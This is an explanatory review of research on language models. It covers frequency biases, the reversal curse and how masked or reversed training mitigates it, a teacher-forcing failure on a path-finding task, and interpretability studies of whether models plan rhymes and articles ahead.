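People are also influenced by what is probable. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people's accuracy on everyday reasoning questions was about 0.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation drop in the wording's predictability. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that a word's frequency was the best predictor of how often people produced it in a word-fluency task, and the same was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

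People also combine a prior with weak evidence, for example when they use context to read bad handwriting, so a preference for probable answers is not distinctive of next-token training. McCoy and colleagues expect people to be better at ignoring probability when they have a rule to follow, such as moving each letter back 12 places. They did not test people on their tasks, so this remains a conjecture.

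### What the objective and the data each contribute

If people in a corpus always decoded ciphers correctly, a perfect predictor of that corpus would also decode them correctly, however strange the message. The lowest-loss model therefore would not be sensitive to how probable the answer is. That sensitivity appears when a model has learned a task incompletely. The training objective, cross-entropy loss, rewards a model for matching frequencies, so when the model can't tell from the input which answer is right, its best prediction favours the answers that are more common in such contexts.

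The objective also helps explain why models learn rare tasks less well, since errors on a cipher that almost nobody uses add very little to the average loss. Neither of these arguments depends on predicting tokens from left to right, so both should also apply to models that fill in hidden tokens. The evidence on this is limited. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), left-to-right models trained on general text favoured the more common senses of "may" and "must" on one dataset, while frequency seemed to matter less for models that fill in hidden tokens.

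The training data determine which answers and tasks benefit. The loss function doesn't favour a shift of 13 over a shift of 12, or "own" over "owl". If forum users had used a shift of 12 to hide spoilers, the same training should have produced a model better at 12. Researchers could test this by training two identical networks on corpora that differ only in which shift is common. The existing evidence is less direct because it relies on estimated frequencies and on models that had also gone through post-training.

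## Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for a child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted any success in ten attempts. They use the term "reversal curse" for the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to complete "B is" with A.

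Testing with celebrities is imperfect because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training text mentions the parent first. So the researchers invented people and fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on facts about them. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each kind had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the model was right 50.0% of the time on name-first facts, where it had to produce a whole description, and 96.7% of the time on description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0.0% of the time on name-first facts and 0.1% on description-first facts.

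When questions reversed the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one from the set. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra facts stated in both orders made no difference. Yet when the researchers put a fact in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it every time. The failure is therefore in recall from the parameters. GPT-4's trouble with reversing a list of words is different, because there the prompt contains all the necessary information.

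### What the left-to-right loss leaves out

Imagine a corpus of 1,000 equally common sentences, each of which names a different director and then that director's only film. If every name and title is a single token, the loss on a sentence is

−ln p(director) − ln p(film | director)

The best model gives each director a probability of 1/1,000 and then gives that director's film a probability of 1, so its loss is 6.9 nats. No sentence in the corpus begins with a film, so the loss doesn't depend on p(director | film). The model could respond to a title with the right director, the wrong one or an unrelated word, and its loss would still be 6.9 nats.

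The chain rule also allows the opposite split, p(film) · p(director | film), which has the same minimum loss. In a sense, the left-to-right model already contains the information needed to identify a film's director, because someone could enter all 1,000 directors in turn and see which one leads to that title. But training does not push the network to make the answer available in a single prediction that starts from the title.

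In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) treat one-directional recall as one case of a wider problem. The tokens of a text can be predicted one at a time in any order, and a text of D tokens has D! possible orders (120 for five tokens). The true probabilities of the tokens multiply to the same probability for the whole text in every order, but a network that predicts perfectly in one order may do badly in another.

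Real text is less one-sided than this corpus because people vary the order in which they state a fact. Berglund and colleagues point out that a text containing "A is B" therefore makes "B is A" more likely to appear elsewhere. A perfect predictor of human writing would complete the sentence in both directions. A model with the reversal curse has a loss only slightly above the minimum, because obscure facts are rare.

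### The same facts with a different objective

If the left-to-right order is responsible, a different objective should help even when the facts stay the same. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models that can be trained either by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank infilling, in which the model predicts a missing stretch of text from the words on both sides of it. They used each objective to fine-tune the same models on the same name-first facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented people. The 2-billion-parameter model correctly answered 0% of the reversed questions after next-token prediction and 88% after blank infilling. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0% and 74%.

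Blank infilling is a masked objective, like those of BERT and masked diffusion models, so the loss is computed only on the hidden tokens. When the hidden tokens are "Daphne Barrington" and the film is visible, the loss includes −ln p(director | film), which left-to-right training lacks.

The share of hidden tokens matters. BERT's developers hid about 15% of tokens, and at that rate all three tokens of a three-token name disappear together only 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, part of the name remains visible as a clue. Masked diffusion avoids this problem because the training program draws a new share t, between 0 and 1, for each text. It then hides the whole name 25% of the time. The loss is the average over many texts and masks of

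(1/t) · Σ −ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t compensates for the larger number of hidden tokens when t is high. Kitouni and colleagues show that this amounts to training on all possible orders at once.

One study compared left-to-right training with masking at fixed and varying rates. In one task, a model learned pairs of keys and values and then had to recall one from the other. Left-to-right training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. Masking at a fixed rate gave 21% and 22%, and masking at a varying rate gave 100% in both directions. On invented biographies, left-to-right models never recovered a person's name from a birth date, while varying-rate masking did so 68% of the time. The gain was much smaller on Wikipedia text, where varying-rate masking raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward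 accuracy from 14% to 11%. Learning to predict in every order is harder than learning to predict in one, and backward accuracy on the biographies kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. To write a reply, LLaDA starts with only blanks, predicts them all at once, keeps some of the predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats. The researchers gave it lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next line or the previous one.

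| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA has the smallest gap between the two directions, but mostly because it is much worse at giving the next line. It beats Qwen by only 4.4 points on previous lines. The models were also trained on different text, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the training objective than the GLM experiment.

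### Why masked training transfers to a new word order

Masked training fills the gap in the loss, but this doesn't fully explain why it works. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to complete "___ is B", whereas the reversed question is "B is ___". The clue and answer are the same but swap positions, and the loss doesn't guarantee that a model that can fill the first blank can also fill the second.

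Their explanation starts from a network with a single layer. When this network fills a blank at position i, a visible token B at position j adds

αᵢⱼ · Y(A, B)

to the score of the answer A. The number Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, wherever B stands. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how much of that support reaches the blank, and it depends on the positions. Training on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B), which the network also uses to answer "B is ___". The reversed question succeeds if enough attention still goes to B when B is on the left. Left-to-right training on "A is B" instead increases Y(B, A), the support that A gives to B, which is no use for recalling A.

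Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on short sequences that always contained a pair of letters in the same order. Depending on the length of the sequence, masked networks answered between 34% and 56% of the reversed questions, while left-to-right networks answered none. The researchers then kept the masked objective and the data and changed only how the network encodes position. For sequences of ten tokens, the results were:

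| Position encoding | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With absolute positions, the network mixes a token's position into the token's vector, so the support that B gives to A changes when B moves. With RoPE and ALiBi, position affects only the attention weights, which ALiBi changes by adding a term that depends on distance. All three networks had nearly the same accuracy in the trained order, so the large differences in accuracy in the reversed order come from the architecture.

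The proofs cover only one-layer networks, so the researchers also tested a larger model, LLaDA, by fine-tuning it on parent–child facts stated in one order. The probability of the correct answer in the reverse order rose steadily during training but stayed below the probability of the correct answer in the trained order.

### Two directions stored as two entries

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film seems to learn one fact, which they can recall from either her name or the film's title. A model that passes a reversal test might also have learned one fact, or it might have learned two, one for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which. They call the entity that comes first in the training sentence the source and the other the target, so a reversed question gives the target and asks for the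 source.

They compared ordinary next-token training with masked training, as in BERT, and with what they call next-token training with masked context. In the latter, the model reads a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden, then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. This keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. But if the copy hides the source, the model has to work it out from the target before it can write the sentence.

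Their simplest dataset had 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations. The training data gave almost every fact in both directions, which was plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible. The researchers held out the reverse of 200 facts for the test. A second dataset compared nonsense entities, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed questions in all three datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the alternatives on these questions.

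| Facts | Masked training | Next-token training with masked context | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two methods on the last two datasets is hard to interpret, because masked training used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other method used Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The last column is more informative, because it shows that seeing the words on both sides of a blank doesn't help with reversal unless the model sometimes has to recover the source.

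Another experiment showed that this failure isn't specific to reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model, hiding the source and the relation but never the target. The model used the target as a clue during training but didn't learn to produce it, and its accuracy was 0% when they asked for the target in the original order.

However, training a model to predict the source was not always enough. On the simple facts, masked training worked reliably only when it sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target. This fits Jeon and colleagues' point that learning to fill one blank does not necessarily carry over to another.

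To study how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity at the point where it gives its answer. If a model stored a fact once, the activity for that fact and its reverse should be more alike than the activity for two unrelated facts. Across 20 facts, the activity for the two directions was far apart under both methods, and in the masked model a reversed fact was about as distant as an unrelated one.

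A fixed transformation could still link two distant patterns. For example, adding the same vector might turn any forward fact into its reverse. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from the activity for the original, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. With masked context, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the two directions are stored as separate entries under both methods.

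After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had not simply learned that the two names go together. But Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier can't detect a more complicated link between the two directions. A stronger test would change the stored fact in one direction and check whether the other changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite such an experiment on left-to-right models, by Meng and colleagues, in which editing a fact did not change its reverse.

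Separate entries are compatible with the shared storage in Jeon and colleagues' theory. According to the theory, a network shares the support that B gives to A across both word orders. The support that A gives to B is a different number, and a network trained with masking has to learn both.

### Adding reversed text

Developers can also reduce the reversal curse by changing the data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the next-token loss but trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing the order of all the words helped little with long names, because the model then learned to write the names themselves backwards. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing only the order of the chunks worked better. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions about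 the invented celebrities rose from 0% to 99% when the answer was a name, and from 4% to 70% when it was a description.

Adding reversed text to the training data also changes the objective in effect. Predicting a reversed sentence from left to right is the same as predicting the original from right to left, so the reversed text adds the missing term, p(director | film), to the loss, as masking does. These results therefore don't show that the failure comes from the data rather than the objective.

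The training data explain which facts a model can't reverse. A large corpus usually states common facts in both orders, but many rare facts appear only once, so the model sees them in only one order. Some well-known text also has a fixed order. Golovneva and colleagues found that GPT-4 could continue the American national anthem from a given line, but got it wrong when they asked for the line before.

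### Left-to-right models that can reverse facts

The strongest evidence that the objective is not the whole explanation comes from left-to-right models that answer reversed questions without having seen the reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 invented couples. For each couple, they trained it to answer three questions:

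- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

None of these questions gives Bob's name and asks for his wife, but the first and third encourage the network to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike. What it learns about the wife of Alice's husband can then carry over to Bob. Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%. Some of the remaining errors came from the shortcut of copying the name in the question, which gave the answer "Bob".

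The result depended heavily on details unrelated to the next-token objective. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and 10% when each name had three. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. A plainer version of the extra data, "The name of Alice is? Alice", did not work at all.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation for the importance of names. Binding means combining scattered information into a single concept, in a brain or a network. A language model uses its lower layers to recognise a name it reads and its upper layers to prepare a name it is about to write. Wang and Sun conjecture that the model fails to connect the two, so that it in effect represents Daphne Barrington as one person when she is the subject of a sentence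 and as another when she is the answer.

To test this, Wang and Sun gave each entity its own single vector in place of a name. They trained standard left-to-right networks on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. For the directions left out of training, the networks' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 means it always came second. When the entities had two-token names instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

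The researchers also propose that similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so a training step that changes what the model has stored about one person also changes what it has stored about another with a similar name. In line with both proposed causes, a network that predicted an entity's internal vector instead of its name could reverse facts, but did worse as more entities shared parts of their names. Giving each name its own place in memory improved the results. These designs relied on the researchers knowing where the entities were in each sentence, so they support the explanation but aren't a general remedy.

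The reversal curse therefore does not strictly follow from the next-token objective, because some models trained with that loss do not have it. Left-to-right prediction explains why a sentence that states a fact in one direction provides no direct training in the other. Cross-entropy is not responsible, since masked models use it too. Whether a model can still answer the reversed question depends on whether it represents an entity the same way when reading its name as when writing it, which the next-token loss does not require.

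## Planning ahead: a path-finding task and a rhyming couplet

A language model can't erase a token it has written. Some critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that errors must therefore accumulate in long texts. If the chance of an error is 1% at every token, the chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

This calculation assumes a fixed error rate and a single right answer, although most texts have many acceptable continuations. It also describes a model that has learned to predict the next token accurately but makes errors while generating. Nagarajan and Bachmann object that this confuses training with generation. A program that checked each step and went back after an error could still get good results from such a model, but not from one that had never learned the right prediction. Nagarajan and Bachmann found a simple task on which teacher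 forcing fails to teach the model that prediction.

### A map with one difficult step

The task is to find a route on a star-shaped map, in which several arms lead out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order, with the point nearer the centre first in each pair, and then gives the start and the goal. A small example would be:

28–61, 3–12, 7–28, 12–45, 61–9, 7–3; start 7, goal 9

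The answer is 7, 28, 61, 9. Working forwards, a solver has two choices at 7 and can't tell which is right without following the arms. Working backwards is easy, because only 61 leads to 9, only 28 leads to 61, and only 7 leads to 28.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each point with the correct earlier points in its context. When it predicts 61, it already has 7 and 28, so it only needs to find the pair that starts with 28 and copy the other number. The same lookup gives 9. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup fails only for 28, because two pairs start with 7.

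Once the model has learned the lookup, the loss on the later points no longer trains it to trace the path backwards. Only the loss on the first step does, and that loss doesn't fall when the model has learned just part of the solution. To get the first step right, the model has to carry out several operations in sequence internally, and one wrong operation usually spoils the result. If there were four operations with ten candidates for each, training would have to find one combination out of 10,000 without feedback on partly correct ones.

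The list of connections determines the first step, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss there. On a map with five arms, a model that can only guess has an average loss of at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats, at that step. The failure comes from the way teacher forcing guides the search for a solution, not from the objective, since a model with near-minimal loss on new maps would not have it.

### Accuracy under three kinds of training

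Nagarajan and Bachmann trained several networks on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape with different numbers. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained Transformer, got the complete route right.

| Arms | Points on the route | Standard training | Teacherless training | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
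| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did about as well as if it had picked an arm at random and then followed it correctly. Mamba, a recurrent network with a different architecture, failed in the same way.

Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers put a random neighbour of the centre into the answer, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time on maps with up to ten arms, even if it led away from the goal. When given the correct first step, a small Transformer's accuracy barely fell on routes of up to 40 points, so accumulated errors were not the problem. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. With five arms, it was right 18.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The first step is therefore hard to learn from its own token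 alone, even when training leaves out the steps the model could predict by lookup.

In the reversed version, the model writes the route from the goal back to the centre, so every step is a simple lookup. The model is still trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the failure depends on both teacher forcing and an order that puts the difficult step first.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens. The model can't copy from earlier steps, so it has to predict the whole route from the map. GPT-2 Large learned the points near the goal first and then worked back towards the centre, which shows that the network could learn the solution in the original order. But the method failed completely on the longest routes and on the maps with the most arms. A smaller Transformer trained from scratch learned only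 the easiest map this way, and Mamba learned none.

Nagarajan and Bachmann did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They found a milder effect in three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer examples than standard training but more than training on reversed answers. They also suggest training models to write out intermediate steps. On the map task, a model could first write the route backwards and then reverse it, which would replace the difficult step with several easy ones.

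Another remedy gives the network more computation before it outputs a token. *Thinking into the Future* describes a method where the network feeds its internal states back to itself for several steps, and training compares each of these states with a token further ahead in the text. On full-size Sudoku puzzles, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding blank tokens without the lookahead training left accuracy at 12.5%, so extra computation alone did not produce the gain. On mazes, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

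### Tasks with many right answers

Unlike a route on the star-shaped map, many kinds of writing have no single right answer. In a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of the punchline before choosing the shoes and the spies. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a task in which a model learns triples of two "siblings" followed by their "parent", then has to produce new triples that fit the same hidden family tree. The parent comes last, but the model needs to settle on it first to choose two siblings that match.

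Their other tasks were to find triangles in a memorised network and to write lists of connections that form a circle or a line when rearranged. The score was the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored higher on all four tasks and reproduced fewer training examples after teacherless training than after next-token training.

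This failure is milder than the one on the star-shaped map, because next-token training did learn the tasks, only less efficiently. But it appeared even when the model had to look just two tokens ahead. Changing the order doesn't always solve the problem either. Putting the parent first should make the sibling task easier, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue that some of their tasks have no order that suits next-token learning. In a triangle, for example, the choice of each corner depends on the other two.

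The researchers also put a random string at the start of each training example. Given new random strings, the trained model produced varied, original answers even when the program always took the most probable token. They suggest that the string lets the network select one idea before it starts, and that without it the network has to process all the possible ideas at once to compute the right probabilities for the first token.

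### How the loss can reward preparation

Despite these failures, next-token training can reward a model for looking further ahead, because people plan what they write. Suppose the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 80% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 20% of the time. A model that anticipates these nouns can assign probabilities of 0.8 to "an" and 0.2 to "a", for an average loss of 0.50 nats on the article. A model that ignored the nouns and assigned 0.85 to "a" and 0.15 to "an", because "a" is more common overall, would have an average loss of 1.55 nats. To predict the article well here, the model needs some information about the noun that follows it.

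The loss on later tokens also affects what the network computes at earlier ones. A Transformer produces internal states at each position, and later positions can read them through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. Write θᵢ for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is then

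Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all positions i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j > i change the computation at one position to improve predictions at later positions. Training can therefore lead a network to compute something at one token that is useful only ten tokens later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with a "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the network computes only what helps with the current prediction, and those computations happen to help with later predictions too. To distinguish the two, they removed the terms with j greater than i from the gradient. They call this myopic training because each position learns only from its own loss.

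They first tried this on an artificial task. At each position, a small network received a number and usually had to return it unchanged. Occasionally, it instead had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is much easier if it has already computed each result when the number arrived. When the sum was needed only 1% of the time, any given result had about a 90% chance of never being used. The ordinary network still learned to compute the results in advance. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

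On real text, myopic training made little difference to small models such as GPT-2, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important as models get larger.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' internal states into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes before an answer revealed about the codes during it. In tasks governed by local grammar, the earlier states mainly held information about the next token. In tasks that required looking further ahead, they also held information about later tokens and about correct answers that the model did not give. Training models to predict several tokens at once only modestly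 reduced their focus on the next token. The measure shows what information the states share but not whether the model uses it.

Pre-caching is also not enough for planning in the everyday sense, which includes choosing steps that lead to a goal. During pretraining, every word comes from the corpus, so the loss never directly rewards a model for choosing words that make a later one fit, though it does reward predicting writers who choose their words this way. When the model generates text from those predictions, it may choose words in a similar way.

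### Planning a word in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from a couplet. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

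When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, they inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the experiment does not show that the model always plans.

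In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. Suppose a model has a representation of Austin after reading "The capital of Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. The model writes "is" before "Austin", but it would do so whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

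The accountant sentence is a simple test of both parts because the article depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used it and similar sentences to test Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

To see how, the researchers used auxiliary networks called transcoders, which break a model's activity into patterns that mostly stand for single concepts. In the largest model, a pattern for "accountant" was active before the article and increased the probability of "an". When the researchers removed such patterns, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they strengthened the patterns fivefold in sentences that a model had got wrong, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because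 "a" is the usual choice and needs no preparation.

Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the verb depends on a number that the model has to work out. This addresses the objection that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Smaller models could often calculate the number but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

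Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found the same kind of effect in all 23 open models they tested. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and included base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and averaged each model's internal states over many questions with the same answer. Subtracting one average from another gave a vector pointing from one answer to the other. Adding a multiple of this vector at the question mark changed the noun in the answer and also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

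Base models also showed the effect, so this kind of planning does not require post-training, though instruction tuning strengthened it on several measures.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

The studies disagree about couplets, which require planning further ahead than choosing an article to fit a noun. Hanna and Ameisen identified patterns for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line, then weakened those for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger Qwen models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, since these models rhymed correctly in only about 60% of couplets without any intervention.

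To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the new second line and asked the model to fill it in while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily than after the original second line, but it did equally well with both. They conclude that the models planned the sound of the ending but did little to prepare for it.

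The researchers suggest that the models write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end, patterns that track position in the line cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. In a few couplets, the researchers also found patterns for specific words, such as one for "night" that appeared shortly before the phrase "in the night". Activating these patterns in ordinary stories could produce whole phrases, so larger models may plan a few words ahead without planning a whole line.

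Maar and colleagues used a different test and concluded that models of all sizes plan backwards. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, so the model had no sign that it was completing a rhyme. All 23 models still supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than expected by chance. When the researchers had steered the second line towards another rhyme, the models supplied that rhyme at a similar rate, so the steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

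In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards a rhyme with "rain" made "sun and rain" the more likely ending. The researchers traced the effect to two attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another. They changed only these two heads' activity, setting it to what it would have been under steering. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the choice between the two endings.

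Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could retrieve the new rhyme from it regardless of the middle of the second line. This could have hidden a small amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made their test more sensitive. But their test can also detect a short phrase that begins just before the rhyme, so their result does not show that the model planned the whole line from the start.

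*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer contrast, using the original carrot couplet. Given the same first line, Gemma-2-2B continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers found no pattern that both represented a later word and influenced the words before it. The model had improvised a good rhyme, as patterns related to "habit" became important only when it was about to write the word. These patterns seemed to combine the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

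The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it had to put a comma after the list's name and later use the number 1 to specify that item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a pattern for the later 1, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. Across 60 programming tasks, they found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The base version also planned, though less effectively, so they conclude that instruction tuning refined this planning rather than created it.

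### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned words appeared at the line break, so researchers looked for planned rhymes there in other models. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state. To test whether the model uses that information, they replace the state with one from another prompt, as in the earlier example of France and Italy, a method called activation patching.

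*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both methods to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was much easier to predict from the line break than from the first token of the second line. For Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seemed to be doing something specific to rhyme.

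For the patching test, the researchers used pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on the line ending in "fear", saved its internal states, and inserted them while it was completing the line ending in "fright". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the replacement word when the researchers replaced the states in every layer at one position.

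| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. The largest Qwen and Llama models also had that information there, but they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. With a probe alone, all three models would have seemed to work in much the same way.

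Ma and Rui tracked the rhyme information through Gemma-3-27B by changing the model's state at one layer at a time. In the early layers, changing the state at the last word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stopped working, and changing the state at the line break began to work instead. This effect was strongest at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of rhymes.

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing any one head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of rhymes. Changing only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Random sets of five heads had no effect.

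The exact figures are uncertain because the patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% result runs from 48% to 78%. But the contrast between models is large, and Ma and Rui found it again when they used averaged steering vectors and many more prompts. Maar and colleagues' results agree. Steering at the last word worked in every model they tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This effect appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, so they must have acquired this route before instruction tuning.

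Whether the other models plan depends on the definition, and the four studies require different effects when researchers change an internal state:

| Study | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | The later word or concept, and the words before it, which must make it fit |
| Maar and colleagues | The rhyme or answer, and the words before it, which must make it more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | The very next token and at least one other before the planned word, which must disappear |
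| Ma and Rui | The rhyme, with no condition on the words before it |

Ma and Rui's condition is the easiest to meet, and the last word of the first line meets it in most of their models. But changing the model's state at "fright" is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that used "fright" only when it reached the rhyming word would respond the same way, so the result is weak evidence of a plan. An effect at the line break is more informative, because the model must have carried information about the rhyme forward to that point. It still doesn't show that the planned ending shaped the middle of the line. Showing that requires one of the tests for backward planning.

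Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning appears mainly in larger models. A model that fails to predict "an" receives it from the training text anyway, and can then predict "accountant" without planning for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own choice of article, but none of the rhyme studies tested this.

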